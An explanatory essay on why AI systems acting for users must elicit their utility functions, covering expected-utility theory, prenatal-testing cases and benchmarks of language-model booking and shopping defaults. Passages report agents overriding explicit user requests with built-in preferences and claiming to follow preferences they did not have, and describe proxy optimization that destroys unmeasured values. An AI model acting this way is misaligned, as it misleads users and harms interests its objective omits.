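# Utility elicitation for AI systems acting on behalf of users: why user utility functions cannot be built in advance

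## What must a system know about a user before it can decide for her?

Utility elicitation is the practice of asking a person questions to find out how much she values each possible result of a decision. Her utility function assigns a number to every possible result, so that she prefers whichever option has the higher number on average. Decision analysts developed elicitation for interviews with human clients, and computer scientists adapted it for software that makes or recommends decisions for its users. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003), Wang and Boutilier wrote that tailoring a decision to a user requires her utility function, "information that generally cannot be built into software in advance".

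They had in mind software for travel planning, product configuration and resource allocation. A travel planner can look up every fare and timetable without learning how much a particular traveller minds arriving late. A car maker's website can list every combination of engine, colour and luggage space that the factory will build, but not what a particular buyer would give up for a larger boot. For resource allocation, Boutilier's course slides, *2534 Lecture 3*, describe a purchasing manager who awards contracts to suppliers. The software finds the cheapest allocation, at $57,500. The manager objects that one supplier gets too much of the business, so the software adds a limit and finds another allocation, at $62,000. Whether spreading the work is worth the extra $4,500 depends on the manager's preferences. In practice, such managers often rerun the software hundreds of times before they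 settle on an allocation.

Travel planners have changed a good deal since 2003. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman et al., 2026) describes agents built on large language models that book flights, compare insurance policies and negotiate prices with little human involvement. These agents still have to find out what the user wants. In the travel test of *AcCoRD* (2026), an agent makes two to four bookings for a trip, choosing among flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. Only one option in each pool satisfies all the traveller's preferences, which the agent has to learn by talking with her. *Who Are We Recommending To?* contrasts a flight "under $500, nonstop, arriving before 6pm", which a traveller can simply ask for, with a dress that feels right for a friend's wedding, where the buyer works out what she wants by looking at dresses. Even the flight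 request doesn't specify how much risk of landing after six the traveller would accept for a lower fare.

### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem, as Wang and Boutilier define it, has four ingredients. The options are the things the system could do for the user, such as the flights it could book or the treatments it could recommend. An outcome is one complete result of the decision, described by everything about it that matters to her. Each option carries a probability for each outcome. Last comes the utility function u, which by convention runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The expected utility of an option d is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

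EU(d) = Σ P(s | d) × u(s), summed over all outcomes s.

The best option for the user is the one with the highest expected utility. Because the probabilities are fixed, expected utility is linear in the utilities of the outcomes, which makes the later computations manageable.

The designer can usually supply everything except the user's utility function, u. For one of their tests, Wang and Boutilier took a database of flights and added the probability of each delay, the probability of missing a connection at a given airport, the likely journey times from the airport to the hotel, and the probability of losing the hotel room after a late arrival. None of these figures depends on who is travelling. But utilities can vary widely from user to user while the rest of the problem stays the same, as Boutilier (2002) had already pointed out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*.

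For example, a traveller can choose between two flights that cost the same, and she cares only about when she arrives. There are three possible outcomes. The system knows that her utility for arriving late the same day is between 0.4 and 0.9, but not the exact value.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability with flight A | Probability with flight B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving on time | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
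| Arriving late the same day | u, between 0.4 and 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Stranded overnight | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Flight A always arrives late, so its expected utility is u. Flight B has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Flight A is better if u is above 0.7, flight B is better if u is below 0.7, and the two are equally good if u is exactly 0.7. Someone who will miss only the first course of a dinner might put u at 0.85, so she should fly A. Someone due at an afternoon job interview, for whom arriving late is not much better than not arriving, might put u at 0.45, so she should fly B. The system could not distinguish these two travellers from flight information alone, even if that information were perfect.

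The word "generally" in the 2003 claim allows for exceptions. If flight B arrived on time 95 times in 100, it would beat flight A for every value of u up to 0.9, and the system could book it without asking the user anything.

### Why a ranking is not enough

Like nearly everyone, the diner and the job candidate prefer arriving on time to arriving late, and arriving late to being stranded. A designer could safely build that ranking into the software, and it would be enough to choose a flight if each flight's outcome were certain. But Flight B offers a chance of something better than a late arrival and a chance of something worse, so the system also needs to know how much the user prefers each outcome to the next.

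Decision theorists call a utility function ordinal if only the order of its numbers is meaningful, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example what goes wrong when someone averages ordinal numbers. One option gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first option has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only an order, the top outcome could equally be numbered 10 instead of 5. The second option then averages 5 and ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

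*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that the ordinalists wanted to give up utility as a numerical quantity, since a person's preference for tea over coffee does not reveal how much more she likes it. For a time this looked like a problem for the whole idea of expected utility, because without a quantity there is nothing to average. Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by using choices between uncertain prospects, which carry more information than choices between certain ones. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. In their example, a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass with an equal chance of containing tea or milk. If she takes the coffee, we can infer that the gap between coffee and milk is larger for her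 than the gap between tea and coffee, without asking her to judge the size of either gap.

The same distinction matters when training language models. Developers commonly train them on human judgments that one response is better than another, which is ordinal information. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method using only such judgments can be guaranteed to select the model its developer would most prefer. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another makes slight improvements on two other prompts. A count of wins favours the second model by two to one, which is the wrong choice if the correction is worth 100 and each slight improvement 0.2. Comparisons may still lead to the right model in particular cases. As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for each improvement, which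 the annotators reported took only about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The tea and coffee example measures one gap against another. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states when a whole set of preferences yields a consistent scale. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning prospects that give each outcome with a stated probability, and a lottery may have other lotteries as prizes. A person is supposed to care only about the final probabilities, however many stages produce them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version the theorem then makes four assumptions:

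- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when the same chance of some third prize C dilutes both.

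Her preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The flights show why this works. By continuity, there is some probability u at which the traveller is indifferent between certainly arriving late and a gamble that gets her there on time with probability u and otherwise strands her. Independence lets us replace every late arrival with that gamble. Flight A then gives her a chance u of arriving on time and flight B gives her a 0.7 chance, and both otherwise leave her stranded. She therefore prefers the flight with the larger chance. The same method works for any number of outcomes, because each is equivalent to some gamble between the best and the worst.

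Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Utility in this sense is not an amount of pleasure, and the theorem does not require the traveller to calculate anything. The zero and the unit of the scale are also arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If every utility is multiplied by 4 and increased by 1, the three outcomes have utilities of 5, 4u + 1 and 1. Flight B is now worth 3.8, and flight A beats it when 4u + 1 exceeds 3.8, which still means u must exceed 0.7. A system can therefore set one person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 without changing which flight is better for them. Using the same scale for everyone is only a convention and does not make their utilities comparable. If a late arrival has a utility of 0.8 for one traveller and 0.5 for another,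 that does not show that the first would enjoy it more. This limitation becomes serious once a system has to divide something between them.

At least two of the four conditions are open to doubt. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness, because a person may be unable to say which of two things she prefers. The best-known objection to independence came from the French economist Maurice Allais in the early 1950s. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets and one that pays $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest, and many of the same people choose the $2,500 lottery. The second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets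 on both sides. Under independence, that change should make no difference to which option a person prefers, so no utility function fits both answers. Many of those who answer this way do not seem irrational. A system that assumes its user's preferences fit expected utility may therefore be wrong about her.

### Asking the traveller

The system can ask about u using the same gamble that defines it. In a standard gamble, the system asks whether the user would rather have some outcome for certain or a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, with a stated probability of the best. Decision analysts traditionally ask her to name the probability at which she is indifferent, which yields the utility at once but requires a precise number. The system can instead fix the probability and ask for a yes or no. Boutilier's slides describe this form as easier to answer but much less informative, since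 each reply only moves one end of a range. Many people find even this form awkward. If the traveller would rather arrive late for certain than take a gamble with probability p of arriving on time, her u is above p; otherwise, it is p or less.

If the system sets p at 0.7, its question is equivalent to asking whether she prefers flight A or flight B, so either answer settles the booking. If it sets p at 0.5, only one answer does. If she prefers the gamble, u is at most 0.5 and the system should book flight B. If she prefers the late arrival, u could still lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, so the system has learned something about u but is no closer to a safe choice.

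Full elicitation continues until the system knows the utility of every outcome to a set precision, while partial elicitation stops as soon as the system can make a good enough decision. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) starts from the view that rational decisions require full knowledge of the utility function, but acknowledges that there are often too many outcomes to obtain it. Boutilier argues that an optimal decision usually needs much less. Some outcomes cannot occur in the case at hand, so their utilities are irrelevant, and others affect the choice too little to be worth asking about. The system can even stop before it is certain which option is best, provided it has a rule for limiting the loss from a mistake, such as minimax regret.

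To choose between the two flights, the system needs to ask the traveller only one yes-or-no question, about a gamble at 0.7. Narrowing u from between 0.4 and 0.9 to a range no wider than 0.01 would take six such questions, each halving the range. But those six answers would still be useful for later trips, when the single answer may not be enough. If she prefers the late arrival at 0.7, and next month flight B's chance of arriving on time rises to 0.8, her u could lie on either side of the new threshold, and the system will have to ask her again.

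## Why can the designer not write the user's utility function in advance?

A designer who wanted to build in the traveller's utility for a late arrival, u, would first have to decide whose u to use. The case for asking each user rests on four claims:

- Designers can model the options and their probabilities once for everybody.
- Utilities differ from one user to the next.
- Some of these differences change which option is best, and then no single built-in function gives every user her best option.
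- Designers cannot foresee every attribute or circumstance that will matter to a user.

The claim about probabilities is a little too strong, because probabilities can also differ between users. In the pregnancy decisions that Chajewska, Koller and Parr modelled, the probability of each outcome depends on the mother's age. A system can look up her age and get the corresponding probabilities from experts or medical data. But her medical record doesn't include how much she minds each outcome, so someone has to ask her.

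The difficulty arises because designers build software for people they do not know, not because utilities are unknowable. A firm that builds purchasing software for a single manager could interview her first and write her answers into the program. It would still be eliciting her utility function, but before delivery.

### A population split in two

Suppose that flight A always arrives late and is worth u to each traveller on a route, where u is 0.9 for half of them and 0.4 for the other half. Flight B is worth 0.7 to all of them. A designer who knows these figures but cannot tell the travellers apart might build in the average u, 0.65. Since 0.65 is below 0.7, the system would book flight B for everyone.

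| What the system does | Expected utility if u = 0.9 | Expected utility if u = 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books flight B for everyone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Books flight A for everyone | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Asks, then books | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Flight B is right for the travellers with u = 0.4, but the others lose 0.2 each if they are booked on it. Booking flight A for everyone would be worse on average, since the travellers with u = 0.4 would lose 0.3 each. Asking each traveller one yes-or-no question, about a gamble at 0.7, avoids both losses. This designer already knows everything about the population, including that nobody in it has a u of 0.65, so better market research would not avoid them.

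The loss of 0.2 is measured on each traveller's own scale, but the averages in the last column compare utilities across travellers. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 does not justify that comparison, so the averages need some caution. Boutilier notes that averaging over possible users makes sense only if their utilities are suitably calibrated, and suggests that readers who are uneasy about this think of the utilities as amounts of money.

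### Prenatal testing after 35

Doctors have sometimes treated a large and varied population as if it had one utility function. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for Down's syndrome in the fetus, chorionic villus sampling or amniocentesis. Both raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more, but it is more accurate and she can have it earlier. The chance that a test will find something rises with her age.

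A full utility function for decisions about prenatal testing contains many numbers, which may differ for every patient. Clinicians therefore often used a single "universal" function for all of them. According to Chajewska, Koller and Parr, this practice led to the recommendation that all women over 35 be tested. They object that such a recommendation rarely suits all women. In their decision model, the best choice depended considerably on the patient's utilities, especially her attitudes to having a child with Down's syndrome and to miscarriage. An age limit is based on the probabilities, but it gives those two concerns the same relative weight for every woman. A 40-year-old who most fears a miscarriage may do better without a test, and a 30-year-old who most fears having a child with Down's syndrome may do better with one.

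Actual patients' answers support the objection. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) used utility functions that Miriam Kuppermann, a medical researcher, had collected for this decision. They worked out the best course for each function at four ages, from the teens to 45. For some functions the same course was best at every age, so turning 35 would be no reason to change it, while for others the best course was different in every age group.

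### Sorting patients into types

The same paper contains the best case for a compromise. If people fall into a few types, the designer could write one utility function for each type, and the system would only have to identify each user's type.

Kuppermann's set contained 70 utility functions, 55 of them complete. Each complete function gave a value to 22 outcomes, on a scale from 0 for the woman's own death to 1 for a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy in which she knew all along that the baby was well. The model allowed 18 strategies, such as "have chorionic villus sampling and, if the result is negative, have no more tests". Only four were best for anyone in the set, and they were the same four at every age. Roughly, one suited women who were not very worried about having a child with Down's syndrome, and another suited women who were very worried. The other two suited women who also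 feared ending a healthy pregnancy, and one of these was for a woman who placed great value on knowing early. The paper calls these descriptions very crude, since women with the same best strategy could have quite different utilities.

To form the types, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues calculated how much expected utility each of two women would lose by following the other's best strategy, and used the average of the two losses as the distance between them. This makes more sense than comparing the numbers in their utility functions, because it ignores differences of taste that would not change the decision. In the flight example, travellers with u = 0.9 and u = 0.75 should both take flight A, so the distance between them is zero. Travellers with u = 0.75 and u = 0.65 have closer numbers, but each would lose 0.05 by taking the other's flight, so the distance between them is 0.05.

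A new patient then answers a short series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on her last answer. Some are about whether she prefers one outcome to another, and the rest are standard gambles with a fixed probability. A teenager answers at most six questions and a 45-year-old at most five, instead of giving 22 numerical values. The questions also differ with age. For teenagers, the most important question is about having no test and then a child with Down's syndrome, because the chance of this is so small that only an extreme view of the outcome would justify testing. For 45-year-olds, attitudes to abortion and miscarriage matter more.

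To test the method, the researchers formed types from part of the set and used them to advise the remaining women. The loss from wrong advice fell steadily as the set grew. It was higher at age 45, probably because rare outcomes are more likely then and small differences in utility can therefore change the best strategy.

Answering six easy questions takes much less effort than answering 22 hard ones. But the designer still has not written the patient's utility function in advance, since the system has to ask her questions to find her type. Someone also had to elicit complete functions from dozens of people beforehand, and the method assumes that new patients will resemble them. A woman unlike any of them would still be assigned to one of the types and receive its advice. With only 55 functions, this could easily happen. If one woman in 50 belonged to a further type, a random sample of 55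 would have about one chance in three of missing that type.

### What designers can know about users in general

A designer can also build in a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions a new user might have. Chajewska, Koller and Parr propose estimating it from the databases that medical centres already collect for cost-benefit studies, using the methods of Chajewska and Koller's *Utilities as Random Variables*. The distribution can have several peaks, one for each distinct group of patients.

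Before it asks any questions, a system with such a prior acts on the average utilities. For the divided travellers it would book flight B, as if the designer had written in 0.65. But under the prior nobody is near 0.65, so the system can calculate that booking without asking loses 0.1 on average. Chajewska, Koller and Parr's algorithm uses calculations of this kind to decide whether another question is worthwhile. Designers can therefore build in what they know about users' preferences in general, as long as the system treats it as a starting point.

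Sometimes the starting point is good enough to act on. If the two groups of travellers had put u at 0.9 and 0.75, flight A would have suited everyone and their disagreement would not have mattered. Or suppose that 95% of travellers have u = 0.9, 5% have u = 0.4, and the system books flight A for all of them. The average loss is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, which may be less than the nuisance of answering a question. Most software reasonably relies on defaults like this. But each traveller in the minority still loses 0.3. That may be acceptable when a few people get the wrong seat, but much less so when they get the wrong medical test. A default is also safe only while the options stay much the same. If flight B became punctual enough to be worth 0.8, travellers with u = 0.75 and u = 0.9 would need different flights.

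### Attributes the designer leaves out

So far we have assumed that the designer has a complete list of what users care about and lacks only the numbers, but the list may also have gaps. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a system pursues an objective that leaves something out.

In this model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The designer gives the system a proxy, an objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The system then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as the limits allow, with no other information about what the person wants.

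Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy's value, so the process could not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer's utility is the sum of four values: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these values cannot add up to more than 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy because they are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of the four can fall below 0.

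| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility rises at first, as previously neglected revenue and engagement improve, but then falls below its starting level. A designer who checked the results only during the first half would conclude that her objective was working.

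In this example the damage is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. The second theorem gives conditions under which it can be arbitrarily large. For any level of utility, however low, pursuing the proxy to the end will bring the person's utility to that level or below if some missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy that rises continuously with the attributes it includes, provided that, for each utility level, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good is compact (here, closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. The condition tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute is worth less to the person or is harder to obtain. When the condition fails, the result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

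These assumptions fit some systems much better than others. A booking agent that knows only about price and arrival time might choose a hotel above a nightclub, but it cannot do worse than the worst hotel on the site, and it stops after one booking. The theorem concerns systems that can keep reshaping their surroundings while nobody revises their objective. Even for these systems, later work finds that the outcome depends on how the proxy differs from the real goal and how capable the agent is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that pushing a proxy to extremes does little harm if the gap between the proxy and the real goal follows a normal distribution, but can do great harm if very large gaps are more common than that. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its objective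 contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a very rough objective can leave people better off. A built-in function that was harmless in a weak system may therefore become dangerous in a stronger one.

One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to make the system leave unmentioned attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do when nobody has a list of those attributes, and it can leave the system with little to do. In the website example, all the resources are in use at the start, so revenue and engagement could not increase unless something else decreased.

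The other remedy is to let the person change the objective as circumstances change. At any moment, the objective should mention the attributes that add most to her utility for the resources they use. In the example, a very small increase in revenue at the start is worth as much to her as an equal increase in diversity but uses about a seventh of the resources, so the objective should mention revenue and engagement. Midway, all four attributes add equally for the resources they use, and she should stop the system or give it a new objective. An objective that is right when the designer writes it can therefore become wrong later, partly because of what the system has done since. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updates of this kind keep improving her utility, provided that the system wastes nothing and does not change the world too much between updates. Combining the two remedies leads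 to the best possible state.

### Gaps in contracts

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with a similar problem. An employer would ideally give a worker a contract that covers every possible circumstance, but such a contract is practically impossible to write. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete but does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

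Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts and the objectives of AI systems are incomplete for largely the same reasons. The people who write them cannot think of everything, and working out every case would take more effort than it is worth. Some things they care about are too hard to describe or measure. They may also leave gaps on purpose, planning to fill them once they know more, much as a system that uses partial elicitation leaves some utilities unknown until a decision depends on them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in specifying objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

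Specifying more of the objective does not always help. Economists have pointed out that paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, precisely rewarding something easy to measure can be worse than not rewarding it if the reward draws effort away from something the designer could not include.

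Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot whose reward depends only on how many boxes it carries across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same terms walks around the vase. She knows she could have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it, so she treats being careful with it as an implied term of her contract.

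Designers cannot write these implied terms into the system because the terms depend on the situation. Nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, though those patients may care very much if the vase is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest building systems that can consult human norms when needed. Agents based on language models now do some of this, having learned a great deal about ordinary expectations from human writing. But the implied terms of a contract are mostly things that nearly everyone would want. An agent can infer from them that it should avoid breaking a vase or booking a hotel in the wrong city, but not whether a traveller would pay $100 more for a better hotel, because reasonable people differ about that.

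### What agents choose when they know little about the user

An agent booking a hotel must make this trade-off even if no one has told it how. In *PriceBench* (2026), Kireyev gave 28 language models the same 3,600 choices between hotels in New York, with no information about the guest. One choice was between a three-star hotel at $148 a night, with a review score of 8.0 out of 10, and a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the cheaper hotel, and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one. Across all the choices, GPT-5.4's bookings averaged $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393.

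Kireyev then fitted a formula to each model's choices, with weights on price, review score and other attributes, which works much like a utility function. Comparing the weights shows how much extra a model would pay for one more point in the review score, when a typical room costs $250. GPT-5.4 would pay $107 extra, and GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model from the same family, would pay $500. Across the models that gave reliable estimates, the highest amount was about 16 times the lowest. The amounts changed with the way Kireyev presented the hotels, but the order of the models stayed the same. The models acquired this trade-off in training, even though it seems unlikely that anyone at these companies decided what a review point should be worth.

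Greater capability does not remove or weaken a model's default. The more capable models in the test chose more consistently, but capability did not predict whether they leaned towards price or quality. Five of the weaker models mostly ignored the hotels' attributes and picked whichever hotel came first at least 88% of the time.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found similar differences in shopping. They told agents that the buyer had no particular requirements and asked them to choose what "would work well for a typical person". Among eight fitness watches, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. Purchases also shifted substantially when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview version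 favoured products in the bottom row of the page and the official release favoured those in the top row, so a buyer making the same request could have received a different product.

The default can also favour low prices in one test and paid extras in another. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, gave web agents tasks such as buying headphones, without stating any preferences. On average the agents chose headphones priced near the bottom tenth of the range, and they tended to favour popular items. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose hotel rooms for an unknown user. These models were generally willing to pay more for extras than guests in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. The two tests shared only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and used different products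 and instructions, so they do not show what caused the difference.

Information about the user changes these defaults. Reusens and colleagues found that models paid less for extras if the user was a student on a tight budget, and more if a company was paying for a comfortable business trip. Examples of the user's past choices had similar effects. But some built-in preferences can outweigh an explicit request. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models and found that each favoured items from certain websites. The models chose an item from a favoured site about two-thirds of the time even when it met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured site.

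A user may have trouble noticing any of this. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models systematically fail to distinguish requests that settle a choice from requests that leave it open. If six flights meet a traveller's conditions, an agent built on such a model may pick one by default and tell her that it followed her preferences.

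## How many answers would a complete utility function take?

A system could avoid defaults by asking its user about every outcome. The choice between two flights had three outcomes and one unknown number, u. With n outcomes there are n − 2 unknowns, because the scale already puts the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1.

Each unknown utility could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each yes-or-no gamble can halve that range, so k gambles leave it 1/2^k wide. Five gambles narrow it to about 0.03 and seven to less than 0.01. A complete utility function therefore takes k × (n − 2) answers. If the utilities could take any values in that range, no other series of yes-or-no questions is guaranteed to need fewer, because each answer might rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities.

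The number of questions is manageable when n is small, but each new attribute multiplies n. If each attribute of a flight has five levels, two attributes give 25 outcomes, three give 125 and six give 5^6 = 15,625. Suppose the six are price, arrival time, arrival airport, length of stopover, seat and baggage allowance. At five gambles for each of the 15,623 unknown utilities, the traveller would face 78,115 questions. If each took her 20 seconds, she would need about 434 hours, or eleven working weeks. A seventh attribute would raise that to more than a year of full-time work. The number of possible bundles of goods also grows exponentially, doubling with each extra item.

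Few users would give a system even one hour. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* puts the usual limit for a whole recommendation session at 20 minutes. In that time, a user could answer questions about 60 gambles, enough to determine 12 numbers.

### When the attributes add up

Nobody has 15,623 separate opinions about flights, because some preferences barely depend on others. A traveller who likes aisle seats, for example, probably likes them about equally whatever her baggage allowance. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013, first presented in 1995) compares this problem with one in probability theory, which critics had long complained needed too many numbers. Researchers had answered them by working out which variables were independent of each other, and the paper proposes doing the same for utilities.

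The simplest case is an additive utility function, which is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute:

u(flight) = u₁(price) + u₂(arrival time) + … + u₆(baggage allowance).

Six terms with five levels each make 30 numbers. We can fix seven of them by convention, by setting the worst level of each attribute to 0 and the best possible flight to 1. The other 23 take 115 gambles, or about 38 minutes. The result is a little less precise than before, because small errors in several terms can add up. The count assumes that the traveller has already named the best and worst level of each attribute, which is easy for price but harder for seats.

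An additive function fits her preferences only if they meet a condition called additive independence. She must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every level of every attribute is as likely in one as in the other, even if the lotteries differ in which levels occur together.

Bacchus and Grove show how easily this can fail. Someone assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. One lottery gives all four outcomes an equal chance, for an expected utility of 2. Another gives an even chance of both or neither, for an expected utility of 2.5. This person prefers the second lottery, even though both offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth.

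Travellers have preferences like this too. Suppose a traveller can fly into either of two airports, and the last train from the far one leaves at midnight. Landing at either airport, before or after midnight, gives four possible outcomes. The other four attributes stay the same, and the scale for this example runs from the worst of these outcomes to the best.

| | Near airport | Far airport |
|---|---|---|
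| Landing in the evening | 1 | 0.9 |
| Landing after midnight | 0.6 | 0 |

An even chance of the best and worst outcomes is worth 0.5 to her. An even chance of the other two is worth 0.75, although both lotteries give her the same chances of landing in the evening and of using the near airport. A system that assumed an additive function and asked about each drawback separately would find that the far airport lowers her utility by 0.1 and landing after midnight lowers it by 0.4. It would then value a flight with both drawbacks at 0.5, and could book her on that flight and leave her at the airport all night.

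Additive functions are nevertheless by far the most common in practice, according to *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012; first published in 2005). Decision analysts also have a weaker condition, utility independence. An attribute is utility independent if the user's preferences among gambles on it don't depend on the levels of the other attributes. The health and wealth example meets this condition because that person always prefers a better chance of health, whether rich or poor. If every attribute meets it, the utility function can include products of the single-attribute terms as well as the terms themselves.

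That still rules out some ordinary tastes. *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny, 2005) describes a diner who likes lamb with red wine best. She is indifferent between lamb with white wine and a vegetable dish with either wine. She ranks beef last, and prefers it with red. So she prefers lamb to the vegetable dish if the wine is red, but has no preference between them if it is white. No formula of this kind can represent her preferences, though nothing about them is irrational.

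### Groups of attributes

One way to represent the diner's preferences is to give food and wine a single term with a separate value for each combination, which assumes nothing about how the two interact. This is the idea behind generalized additive independence (GAI), which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced in 1967 and Bacchus and Grove later named. A GAI utility function is a sum of terms, each covering a small group of attributes, and the groups may overlap. Gonzales and Perny extend their example to a whole meal, with one term for the starter and main course, one for the main course and wine, and one for dessert.

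The condition is weaker than the additive one. The user must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probability to each combination of levels within each group. Fishburn showed that a user's utility function has the GAI form for those groups if and only if the user meets this condition. If arrival time and airport form a group, the traveller's preference between the two lotteries above no longer violates the condition, because the lotteries give different probabilities to landing after midnight at the far airport.

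For the six flight attributes, this one group needs a table of 25 numbers, and the other four attributes need five numbers each. Six of these 45 numbers are again set by convention, which leaves 39 unknowns. The traveller might also care more about her seat on an overnight flight that lands in the morning. Arrival time then belongs to two groups, one with airport and one with seat, and there are 55 unknowns.

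| Structure of the utility function | Unknown numbers | Yes-or-no gambles | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 23 | 115 | 38 minutes |
| One interacting pair | 39 | 195 | 65 minutes |
| Two pairs that share an attribute | 55 | 275 | 92 minutes |
| One group of three | 135 | 675 | 3¾ hours |
| Every pair interacts, but no larger group | 263 | 1,315 | 7⅓ hours |
| No structure | 15,623 | 78,115 | 434 hours |

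Any utility function can be written in GAI form, if necessary with a single group that contains every attribute, so this form reduces the number of answers needed only when the groups are small. The number of combinations in a group grows exponentially with its number of attributes, and Gonzales and Perny consider it unreasonable to elicit terms that cover more than three attributes.

### Filling in the terms

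Structure reduces the number of questions because one answer can apply to many outcomes. Suppose seat is in a group of its own, and the traveller is indifferent between an aisle seat for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best seat and a 0.4 chance of the worst. If the rest of the flight is the same in all three cases, it adds the same utility to both options and cancels out. The answer of 0.6 therefore holds for all 3,125 combinations of the other five attributes.

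For overlapping groups, Gonzales and Perny's procedure starts from a reference outcome, such as an ordinary flight that lands in the evening at the near airport. The system first varies only the airport, then the arrival time as well, until it has filled in the table for that pair. It then moves on to the table for arrival time and seat. Answers about these flights also depend on the first table, but the system already knows that table and can subtract its contribution. It repeats this for each remaining group. Every gamble describes complete flights, but most of their attributes are identical, and Gonzales and Perny expect this to keep the questions simple.

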